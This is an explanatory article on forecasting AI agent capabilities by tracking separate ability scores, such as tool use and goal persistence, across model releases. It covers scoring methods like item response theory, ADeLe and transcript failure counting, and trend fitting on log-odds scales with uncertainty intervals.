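# Predicting future AI agent capability from trends in scores on separate capability dimensions

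## What does it mean to forecast an agent's abilities one dimension at a time?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A model that opens a program's files, edits one, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that answers a single question is not. People who plan for AI want to know what agents will be able to do in a year or in five. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* distinguishes two common ways to forecast this. One is to extrapolate from past capabilities and how fast they changed. The other is to reason from first principles, for example from the resources the human brain uses or the amount of training data in a field.

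Forecasting an agent's abilities one dimension at a time means extrapolating a separate trend for each ability. The forecaster splits the agent's performance into abilities, such as using tools correctly or keeping to a goal, and tracks each one's score across model releases to predict its future score. This produces several predictions, but most people want a single prediction of whether the agent will finish the job.

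### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real bugs from open-source software projects, and an agent passes an item when its fix makes the project's tests succeed. An agent's whole-task success is the share of tasks it completes correctly from start to finish. A capability dimension is one ability that researchers score separately from the others, such as tool-use accuracy. Researchers might measure that as the share of an agent's tool calls that name a real tool and give it valid input. A component trend is the series of scores on one dimension across successive model releases. For example, the tool-use accuracy of every model a company released over two years would make one component trend, and the quantitative reasoning scores of the same models would make another.

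Forecasters mostly care about the frontier, the best score reached by any model released up to a given date. If a company releases a small, cheap model that scores lower than its predecessor, the company's own series dips but the frontier stays the same. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecasts the frontier, meaning the best-performing agent at any given time.

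Scores also depend on elicitation, the work done on prompts, tools and computing budget to get the best performance from a model. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety risks, makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumes an agent that has not been optimised and uses no extra computing as it works, and the high forecast draws on the best publicly reported scores. Apollo Research excluded RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering, from the high forecast because it had no public high-elicitation results. A trend that mixes low- and high-elicitation scores can jump because of a better prompt, even if the model has barely changed.

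A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. (Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers directed and checked it.) GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts score. After that, scores may level off only because the test has no harder questions, even if models are still improving.

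Partly for this reason, many forecasters use an aggregate index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example. An Elo rating also gives each model one number, but calculates it from wins and losses, as in chess, after people vote between the answers of two models.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, introduced it in 2025. Its researchers timed human professionals on a range of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. (A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that turns an unbounded quantity into a probability between 0 and 1.) If a task takes a skilled person time *t*, the agent's fitted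 chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* and *b* are positive numbers that the fit supplies for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter: it equals *h* times (1/4)^(1/b), so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a *b* of 1 has an 80% horizon of fifteen minutes. The hour is the person's hour. The agent itself may need five minutes or a day. As Sarma and colleagues report, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

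### The proposal

The fullest statement of the dimension-by-dimension idea is a short research proposal, *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, which was online by September 2025 but gives no date or author. Xiaoliang Luo probably wrote it, judging by a shared account on the code-hosting service GitHub. The proposal is on the personal site of the account don-tpanic, and the same account holds the code for an earlier paper on image recognition, *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2020). Luo was that paper's first author and was then a researcher at University College London.

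This approach responds to the complaint that existing forecasts rely on proxies such as standard benchmarks and Elo ratings, which come mostly from short, static questions with clear answers. An agent at work sees only part of its surroundings, encounters conflicting sources, and has to notice and correct its own mistakes over many turns. The proposed forecasts would start from what agents did in such settings, with two suggested sets of targets.

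The general abilities come first. The proposal lists five as examples:

- goal persistence, or keeping after an objective through a long sequence of steps
- information reconciliation, or coping with sources that conflict
- tool-use accuracy
- context adherence, or staying within the instructions and facts of a long task
- knowledge grounding, or building on things that exist instead of invented ones

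Researchers would build and refine the list of abilities by asking specialists which ones matter and by studying how current agents fail. Many fields require the same abilities, so results from software work could help forecast how agents will perform in a field such as cybersecurity.

The other targets are ladders of tasks within one field, ranked by difficulty. In software engineering, a ladder might run from basic debugging to reorganising code that spans several scripts. In AI research, it might run from ordinary data-parallel training, where each chip holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, to ZeRO-3, a harder scheme that also splits the model across the chips. Experts could rank the tasks by judgement, by how long they would need themselves, or by how many hints an agent needs before it succeeds. Ladders make forecasts easier to picture. The author argues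 that "80% of SWE-bench by 2030" is abstract compared with a prediction that agents will handle logical bugs spread over ten connected modules. But a ladder takes a lot of work to build, experts may disagree about the ranking, and tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for agents.

The author thinks the most promising start is to forecast the general abilities from observed failures. These abilities describe how an agent works. The author would later add the ladders, whose rungs describe how far an agent gets, and a scheme for counting completed subtasks. The author acknowledges that the general abilities are hard to score automatically, especially at the right level of detail, and that agents at the time did so badly on most of them that their scores might predict little.

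The proposal is a plan and contains no data or fitted trends. The researchers would recruit a team, run a pilot on one or two benchmarks, and finally register predictions before new models come out and check them afterward. No study carrying out the plan appears to have followed under the same name, although others have since worked on parts of it, especially the scoring.

### Four steps, with an example

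The method is to score agents on each dimension, fit a trend to each set of scores, extrapolate the trends, and recombine the results. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a code base it has never seen, after a user reports that a program writes dates wrongly when it exports a file. The agent has to find the cause, change the code and show that the change works.

Reviewers, human or automated, read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did, to see how each model release handled this repair and others like it. They score each dimension separately, largely by noting which kinds of failure occurred. Suppose an older model ran the test program with the wrong settings, gave up when its first repair failed, and relied on a long-outdated comment in the code. It loses marks for tool use, persistence and reconciling information. Its successor runs the tests properly and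 keeps trying but relies on the same comment, so it loses marks only for reconciling information.

The forecaster plots the scores on each dimension by release date and fits a curve to them. In this example, the curve for tool use rises quickly, the curve for persistence rises more slowly, and the curve for reconciling information hardly rises. The forecaster then extrapolates each curve to the date of interest, and would expect agents released then to use tools almost without error, keep going after repeated setbacks, and still believe misleading comments.

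The forecaster then has to combine these expectations into a forecast for the repair, using a formula called the combination rule. An agent with excellent tool use may well succeed if the comments are accurate, but that skill will not be enough if the fault sits behind an outdated comment. The proposal gives little detail about the combination rule. It suggests an average, with weights taken from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the mix of dimensions along which models differ most. But how much models differ on an ability does not determine how much a repair depends on it. If every model were equally bad at reconciling information, that dimension could get very little weight in the average, yet the weakness could still make the repair fail.

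### Two simpler methods

One way to avoid the fourth step is to extrapolate an overall score. In its two-step forecasts, Apollo Research predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then predicts a benchmark score from the rating. For the faulty date export, the forecaster would estimate how strong next year's models will be overall and look up how well models of that strength have tended to do at repairs. The first trend is fairly easy to fit because a great many models have overall scores. The method assumes that the relationship between overall strength and success at repairs will stay the same. If companies put more of a model's later training into code, the model could become better at repairs than its overall score suggests, and the proposal raises this concern.

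The other way is to plot the share of repairs that each release completes and extend the line. This measures whole-task success directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to combine separate scores. But the plot is uninformative while nearly every attempt fails. An agent that finds the fault but botches the repair gets the same zero as one that never opens the right file, so agents can improve for some time before their success rate rises.

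METR's time horizon measures whole-task success, since it counts only completed tasks. The tasks vary widely in length, so weak agents can complete some of them and strong agents still fail at others. But length may not be enough to describe a task. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* lists four properties a forecaster should want in a task attribute: people can measure it, they can interpret it, its trend is stable, and it is sufficient to explain why tasks are difficult. According to the paper, human completion time probably lacks the last property and is becoming harder to measure as tasks get longer. The paper proposes tracking several attributes instead, including the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete a task. Like the proposal that may be Luo's, this one comes from dissatisfaction with a single number, but it breaks down the task rather than the agent.

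### Why anyone would want the detail

The simpler methods can tell a forecaster when agents will probably manage a repair, but little about what prevents them until then. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks for agents that look after companies' computer systems because a single number shows whether an agent failed but never why. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and concluded that reported gains often obscure failures that recur from one evaluation to the next. The review supports examining the components behind a headline score, but it does not establish that those components follow trends steady enough to extrapolate, which a forecast by dimension needs.

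A low score sometimes has little to do with ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. It found refusals and faults in tool use, as well as failure modes distinctive to the models. A model that declines a task scores zero, just like a model that cannot do it, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the zero without reading the transcript may be predicting something other than ability.

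Different abilities also matter for different risks. An agent that breaks into computer networks has to keep pursuing its goal through many failed attempts, so a security team might watch goal persistence most closely. A ministry that uses an agent to prepare briefings has more reason to worry about poor knowledge grounding, because an invented fact can do damage even when no one intends harm. An aggregate index could rise by the same amount in a year whether persistence or grounding improved, but only an improvement in persistence would give the security team reason to act quickly.

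## How is an agent scored on each dimension?

Before fitting a trend for goal persistence or quantitative reasoning, a forecaster needs a score for each model. Researchers have two main ways to get one. They can rate how much of an ability each test item requires and infer a model's ability from the items it passes, or they can read transcripts of agents at work and count the failures of each type. A large published study supports item rating, but it tested models answering questions, not agents. Failure counting suits agents better but has much less evidence to support it.

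### Item response theory

The share of questions a model gets right depends on the questions as well as the model. Psychologists have the same problem with exams, since 70% on an easy paper may show less ability than 50% on a hard one. Their standard solution is item response theory, which puts the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each item on the same scale. In the two-parameter version,

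P(success) = logistic(a(ability − difficulty))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). *Ability* is one number for the model. *Difficulty* is a number for the item, and a model whose ability equals it has a 50% chance of success. The letter *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. If it is one unit below, the chances are 27% and 12%.

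METR's time horizon uses the same curve. Its formula has the logarithm of the horizon *h* as the ability, the logarithm of the human working time *t* as the difficulty, and the agent's *b* in place of the item's *a*.

METR measures each task's difficulty in advance by timing people. Most users of item response theory instead start from a table of which models passed which items, and use a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. An item that only strong models pass gets a high difficulty. An item that weak and strong models pass about equally often gets a low discrimination. A model's ability is latent, meaning researchers estimate it from the pattern of passes and failures and never observe it directly.

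This works well for people, who change slowly as a population, but *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it works less well for AI. The estimates depend on which models and items are in the table, so adding a new generation of models can change the scores of the old ones. Standard versions of the method also can't predict success on an item outside the table. The paper cites two studies, done within a few months of each other, that used factor analysis, a related technique, on language models. One found three underlying abilities and the other found one, probably because they sampled different models.

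### ADeLe: rating the items first

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the difficulties before any model takes the test. Their method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), gives every item a demand level on each of 18 dimensions:

- eleven general abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning
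- five areas of knowledge: natural, formal, applied and social sciences, and everyday knowledge
- two other sources of difficulty: atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need

Volume is included because getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, even though none of them requires more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

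A written rubric defines the levels on each dimension, from 0 (the item requires none of it) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. For most kinds of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the same scales, describes this approach as criterion-referenced, meaning that an item is level 4 if it fits the description of level 4, regardless of how many models pass it.

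To make the dimensions comparable, Zhou and colleagues link the levels to how rare success is among people. It would take a group of about a thousand people to be 95% sure that at least one could answer a level 3 item correctly, and ten thousand for a level 4 item. This is a rule of thumb, and they left proper calibration to later work.

The ADeLe test battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated each question on all 18 dimensions. Five of the paper's authors checked these ratings by rating 900 items themselves, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each item. They first worked alone, then met to discuss large disagreements and agree on a final level. Their index of agreement is 1 when all raters choose the same level and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually consider anything above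 0.7 good. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final levels averaged 0.86. But all five had worked on the project, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

To score a model on a dimension, the researchers keep only the items that demand no more on any other dimension than on that one. At level 3 of natural science, they keep items rated 3 for natural science and 3 or lower for everything else. They calculate the share of items the model passes at each level, fit a falling logistic curve, and find the level at which success drops to 50%. The published scores use the area under the curve, which is usually almost the same number. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scores 4.3 for natural science, so it would pass about half the items at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

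This score is less sensitive to the mix of items than a percentage is. Llama passed 62% of the roughly 3,800 items used for its natural science score. If the researchers copied each level 5 item 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability score would still be 4.3.

The 18 scores together make up the model's ability profile, which can explain results that otherwise look odd. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5 and a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 in those two abilities. It scores 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark with demands around 4 and 5. It also does slightly worse on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, than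 on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA requires less reasoning. The profiles suggest this is because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the demand ratings could predict success on items not used in training. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the model's past results. It used an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to predict whether the model would pass. The ability profile was not an input, so the test supports the demand ratings directly and the profiles only indirectly.

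The main measure was the chance that the predictor would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The random forests averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The forests' predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

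These are good results for so few inputs, but the named abilities don't account for all of the predictive accuracy. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from how familiar, long or guessable an item is.

The test also differs from what a forecaster has to do. Each random forest was trained on one model's results and predicted that same model's results on other items. A forecaster has no results for next year's model and would have to start from an extrapolated profile. Zhou and colleagues say in the paper's 2025 preprint that comparing a profile with an item's demands can predict success, but that a trained predictor is the better option.

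### What ADeLe can't measure

The battery has no items rated above level 5 and few good ones at level 5. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, passed 84% of the battery. For models this strong, success may not fall to 50% anywhere in the tested range, so the curve has to extend past the data. The researchers guide it by assuming that success reaches zero at level 20, and they give that assumed point half of the weight in the fit. A score well above 5 therefore reflects the assumption as much as the model's performance. This matters for forecasting because the newest and strongest models have the least reliable scores.

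The bigger problem for agents is that the battery contains only text questions with checkable answers, and none of the 18 dimensions covers using tools, keeping to a goal over many steps or recovering from a mistake. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones because these are hard to grade automatically. They encourage others to add dimensions for agents.

The scores can also be wrong when a model's abilities are uneven. For example, a model might be strong in formal science, which includes mathematics, but weak in natural science. It fails a physics problem rated 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science because it can do the mathematics but doesn't know the physics. Since formal science is the higher demand, the problem counts as a failure at level 4 of formal science and is excluded from the natural science score, where the failure belongs.

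Suppose half the level 4 items for formal science also require physics, and the model passes 10% of them and 90% of the rest. It then passes 50% at level 4, so its formal science ability is scored at around 4, although its mathematics is much better. If the next release can do the physics, its formal science score will jump without any improvement in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be less accurate when fewer items test one dimension alone.

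### Counting failures in transcripts

Failure counting starts from agents doing real tasks, so it can cover abilities that ADeLe omits. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* proposes that a team turn specialists' notes on agents' failures into a list of failure types, each with a definition and examples. A language model would then use the list to label many more transcripts than people could read. As the team added benchmarks, it would refine the definitions and track failures that appear in only some benchmarks.

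To check the labels, people independently review a random sample of the transcripts, and the team calculates how closely the annotators agree. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading because many failure types are rare. Suppose two annotators each find planning failures in 10 of 100 runs, but only 5 of those runs are the same. They agree on 90 runs, but in 85 of these neither saw a failure. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Annotators who marked 10 runs each at random would agree on 82% of runs on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

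The team would have to repeat this check whenever it changed the labelling model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller Llama model, average agreement with their human ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.74. A switch like that partway through a component trend could look like a change in the agents.

The team also has to decide which mistakes count. An agent may call a tool wrongly, read the error message and correct itself. If annotators count every mistake, this agent loses marks for tool use even though it finished the task. If they count only the mistakes that end a run, they may miss a weakness that would matter on a harder task.

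### Runs that fail early

A trend can be misleading even when every label is correct, because a run that fails early never reaches the later stages. Suppose an agent has to use tools to inspect a computer system and then plan a repair. The table compares an older agent with a newer one that is better with tools but no better at planning.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
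| Fail at tool calls | 60 | 20 |
| Reach planning | 40 | 80 |
| Fail at planning | 10 | 20 |
| Planning failures per run | 10% | 20% |
| Planning failures among runs that reach planning | 25% | 25% |

Both agents fail at planning in 25% of the runs that reach it. Planning failures per run have doubled because more runs now get that far, so a forecaster who extrapolated failures per run would wrongly predict that agents are getting worse at planning. The proposal leaves open whether to divide failures by the number of tasks or subtasks, so anyone who carries it out will have to choose.

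Dividing by the runs that reach a stage can also mislead, because those runs may not be typical. The older agent probably reached planning mostly on easy tasks. Suppose the 40 extra runs that now reach planning are on harder tasks, and half of them fail there. The newer agent would then have 30 planning failures in 80 runs, or 37.5%, even if it plans as well as the older one on every task. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by using only tasks on which both agents reach planning, or by starting both agents at the planning stage with the results of the tool calls supplied.

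Small samples make scoring harder. With 10 failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 38%. If an agent rarely gets past its tool calls, its transcripts provide little evidence about its planning, however many the annotators read.

### Every score depends on a theory of capability

Both methods require researchers to decide what an ability is. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every benchmark score requires this, because a score is an inference from a model's answers, and the inference depends on the researchers' theory of capability, whether or not they state it.

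Even plain accuracy rests on a theory, in which the observed score is a true score plus random error and every item has equal weight. Item response theory assumes a hidden ability and items of different difficulty. A cognitive diagnostic model assumes a set of separate skills and a map of which skills each item requires. It allows for slips by agents that have the skills and lucky guesses by agents that don't. In one version, an agent needs every skill listed for an item, so a single weak skill can cause failure, while in another, any one of the skills is enough. A Bayesian network skill model also lets one skill depend on another.

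Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks, with each question worded in several ways. Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they sometimes rated a result differently. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its ability score was lower on the sarcasm task because the sarcasm questions were easier.

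The choice of which skills to include made a bigger difference. In Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnostic model, poor results on a film recommendation task could lower only the social reasoning estimate. Their Bayesian network also included world knowledge and attributed many of the same failures to it, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher even though the AI models' answers were the same.

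All these theories come from research on people, and they treat mistakes as random. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI, because rewording a question or changing a model's settings can shift its results systematically. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so a low score may reflect the wording as much as the model's ability. Jo and Wilson recommend that researchers state what a higher score should mean and which conditions they held fixed, and check whether their conclusions still hold under another theory.

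One objection is that benchmarks are quick engineering tools and don't need a theory of what they measure. Jo and Wilson accept that simple benchmarks are useful, but point out that people often reuse the scores for broader claims about progress. Forecasts are one such use. Another objection is that a score only needs to predict real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world performance is the final test, and this seems the right standard for forecasting. A forecaster can score old models under several theories and see which version best predicts newer ones.

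But a team has to use the same theory for the whole trend. In the earlier example of the faulty date export, an agent relied on an outdated comment in the code. One team might count this as a failure to reconcile conflicting information, and another as a failure of knowledge grounding. Either choice is defensible, but a team that switches has to rescore the old transcripts. Otherwise one ability will seem to improve and the other to decline when only the labels have changed.

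## How is a trend fitted to the scores and turned into a forecast?

Suppose a team has scored two years of model releases on one dimension, using the same rules throughout. To make a forecast, it chooses which models to include in the trend, puts their scores on a suitable scale, fits a line against release date, extends the line, and converts the result back into the original units. The forecast also needs a range, because the line is usually fitted to only a handful of uncertain scores. The choices made in these steps can change the forecast by several percentage points.

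### Picking the frontier models

To trace the frontier, a forecaster goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one whose score equals or beats every earlier score. The kept scores form a running maximum, which never falls.

A running maximum (the best score so far) can rise by luck alone, because a lucky score stays in the series until another model beats it, while an unlucky one is soon replaced. Suppose twenty models all have a true success rate of 60%, and a team tests each on its own random set of 100 tasks. Chance typically moves a score about 5 points up or down. On average, the first model will score 60%, the best of the first five about 66%, and the best of all twenty about 69%. The frontier rises nine points although no model is better than any other. If companies release more models each year, there are also more chances of a lucky score.

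Longer tests reduce the problem of lucky record scores, and so does retesting each record-holder on fresh tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) limits how long a fluke can last by taking the best model in each two-month window, so a lucky score affects only one point on the plot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) replaces the record with an S-shaped curve, fitted to scores plotted against training compute, that about 98% of models should fall below. A single freak result has little effect on this curve. But the method needs a leaderboard with hundreds of models, because with only twenty the 98% boundary is practically the maximum again.

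### Choosing a scale

Suppose the frontier score on some dimension was 50% at the start, 62% after six months, 73% after twelve and 82% after eighteen. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by about 1.8 percentage points a month and reaches 104% at month 30, which is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%.

The standard remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds of each score. The odds are the successes divided by the failures, so a score *p* has

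log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds keep rising without limit as the score approaches 100%. For the four scores they are 0, 0.49, 0.99 and 1.52, which lie almost exactly on a line:

log-odds = −0.01 + 0.0842 × month

At month 30 the line reaches about 2.52. The logistic function converts this back into a percentage, 1 / (1 + e^(−2.52)) ≈ 93%.

| Month | Observed score | Line through percentages | Line through log-odds |
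|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| 12 | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| 18 | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| 24 | | 94% | 88% |
| 30 | | 104% | 93% |

Both lines come within about a point of every observed score and diverge only when extrapolated, so their fit to past scores would not have given the forecaster a reason to reject the straight one.

On the log-odds scale, steady progress means that the odds of success grow by the same factor each year, here about 2.7. In a year, a score of 50% rises to about 73%, and a score of 96% rises to about 98.5%. This often describes a test with easy and hard items reasonably well, because a model near the top has only the hard ones left to solve.

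A line fitted to log-odds assumes that a perfect score is possible. If a tenth of the items are faulty and no model can pass them, the ceiling is 90%, and a log-odds line adjusted for that ceiling gives about 88% at month 30. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so a line can't be fitted to them. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting the logistic curve directly to the counts of passes and failures.

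Some scores, such as Elo ratings and ADeLe's ability levels, need no conversion because they have no upper limit. For time horizons, forecasters usually take the logarithm, so that a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Fitting such a line doesn't settle whether that growth can last.

### Stating the uncertainty

The four log-odds lie so close to the fitted line that the textbook formula gives a 95% prediction interval of only 92% to 93% for month 30. That range is far too narrow, because the formula estimates the noise from the scatter around the line, and four points can line up well by luck.

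A forecaster can do better by accounting for how precise each score was. If each came from 100 independent tasks, sampling error alone widens the range to between 85% and 96%. With 1,000 tasks, the range would be much narrower, but it would still leave out other errors, such as a change in elicitation between releases.

The newest score also affects the forecast more than the others do. In this example, an error in the month-18 log-odds is multiplied by 1.3 in the month-30 forecast. If the last model had scored 78% instead of 82%, the forecast would drop from 93% to 90%. Later models have also not had time to confirm the newest record, so a forecaster should be suspicious of a trend that steepens at the last point.

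In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues combined results from many benchmarks into one ability score per model and fitted a line to the frontier. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They forecast a gain of 1.8 units over three years, which they call a naive forecast. The interval on the slope implies a three-year gain of about 1.35 to 2.0 units.

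But such an interval assumes that the trend is a single line, and covers only the uncertainty about where that line runs. Ho and colleagues note that the trend may already have changed. Every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. If that training changed the trend, a single line fitted to scores from before and after the change describes neither period well.

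### One step or two

The main worked-out method for forecasting agents comes from Apollo Research's study of February 2025, which compared forecasts made directly from a model's release date with forecasts that pass through a measure of general ability. In their simplest form, the direct forecasts use one equation:

score = logistic(a + b × date)

The indirect forecasts use two:

ability = c + d × date

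score = logistic(g + k × ability)

The fit determines the values of the letters. For the ability measure, Apollo Research tried Elo ratings and the first principal component, which is the weighted mix of benchmark scores along which models differ most. It used either release date or training compute as the input, and combining these two inputs with three routes to a forecast gave six methods.

Suppose the best model today has an Elo rating of 1300 and the frontier gains 100 points a year. Suppose past models with a rating of 1350 passed half of a benchmark's tasks, and every 50 points of rating added 1 to the log-odds of passing. Today's best model should then score about 27%, and next year's about 73%. If the frontier gains only 80 points, the forecast for next year falls to about 65%, and if it gains 120, it rises to about 80%. A modest error in the rating trend causes a large error in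 the forecast score because the logistic curve is steep in the middle.

Substituting the ability equation into the score equation gives a logistic curve in the date, just as the direct forecast does, but the indirect route can use more data. A direct forecast of the frontier can use only the few models that led on that particular benchmark. On the indirect route, every model with both a rating and a benchmark score helps to show how ability relates to success, including small models that never led. The ability trend can also use models that nobody ran on the benchmark.

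Apollo Research backtested the methods on 38 language models from a public leaderboard, fitting each method to older models and testing its predictions on newer ones. For frontier models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when the forecast used only the release date, 9.5 when it used Elo ratings as an intermediate step, and 8.2 when the intermediate step was the first principal component.

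Forecasting by way of general ability therefore cut the error by a quarter to a third. The gap between the two ability measures is too small to mean much with so few models. Apollo Research used Elo ratings for its forecasts of agent benchmarks at the start of 2026, although the principal component had done slightly better. Elo ratings are easier to obtain, since a principal component needs results for every model on the same set of benchmarks.

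This backtest is better support than most forecasting methods have, but the leaderboard consisted of text questions, so it doesn't show that the same relationship holds for agents that use tools over many steps. The leaderboard also predates most reasoning models. The method did well while companies improved models mainly by making them larger, and it may do worse once they improve them in another way. Apollo Research acknowledged that its forecasts might be too conservative for this reason.

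### Lines through the ADeLe scores

Apollo Research forecast whole benchmarks. A 2026 analysis came closer to forecasting by dimension because it fitted trends to ability profiles from ADeLe. The analysts matched the profiles of 21 language models to the models' release dates. They sorted the 18 dimensions into 10 groups and gave each model one score per group, the harmonic mean of its scores in that group. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower scores than the ordinary average does (for levels 2 and 6, it is 3 rather than 4). In each group, they kept only the models that equalled or beat every earlier one, and fitted a straight line to their scores with a 95% interval.

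The lines fitted well in every group except Attention and Scan, which covers how well a model finds and keeps track of relevant details. No group showed a plateau. For comparison, the analysts used 183 questions from an international school test to work out the profile of a 13-to-14-year-old scoring in about the top fifth. The frontier passed that profile between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in every group where they could make the comparison.

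The result for Volume is the easiest to interpret because, above the lowest levels, each extra level means ten times as much human working time. A straight line in levels therefore means exponential growth in time. METR also found exponential growth, with time horizons doubling at regular intervals, although the two methods use different tasks and their absolute values are hard to compare.

This is encouraging evidence for forecasters that separate abilities can follow regular trends. But by the end of the series the trend had passed level 5 in every group, and ADeLe's scores are least reliable above that level. These latest scores also influence an extrapolation the most.

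The sample also contained none of Anthropic's Claude models, which have often been among the strongest. Adding them could raise the frontier but not lower it, and could make its slope steeper or shallower, depending on whether they would have led late or early in the period. ADeLe has no dimension for tool use or goal persistence, so the analysis gives no trend for either.

### Letting dimensions share information

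Each line uses only those of the twenty-one models that led their group at release, so it has few data points. A team scoring agents from transcripts would probably have fewer models, because each score takes many long runs. If the team fits each dimension separately, a couple of odd scores can make one ability appear to improve quickly and another appear not to improve at all.

A hierarchical model fits all the dimensions together. It treats their slopes as related, so that each dimension's estimate draws partly on its own scores and partly on the others. In the simplest case,

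pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the dimension's own slope, and *τ* (tau), which the model estimates from the data, is how much the true slopes vary between dimensions. When a dimension has plenty of data, *s* is small and *w* is close to 1, so the pooled slope stays close to the dimension's own slope. When it has little data, the pooled slope moves towards the average.

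Suppose log-odds rise by 0.08 a month on average across dimensions, with a *τ* of 0.02. Tool use and goal persistence both appear to rise by 0.12. The slope for tool use has a standard error of 0.01, so *w* is 0.8 and the pooled slope is 0.112. The slope for goal persistence has a standard error of 0.04, so *w* is 0.2 and the pooled slope is 0.088. If goal persistence is now at 50%, it would reach 95% in two years at its own slope and 89% at the pooled slope.

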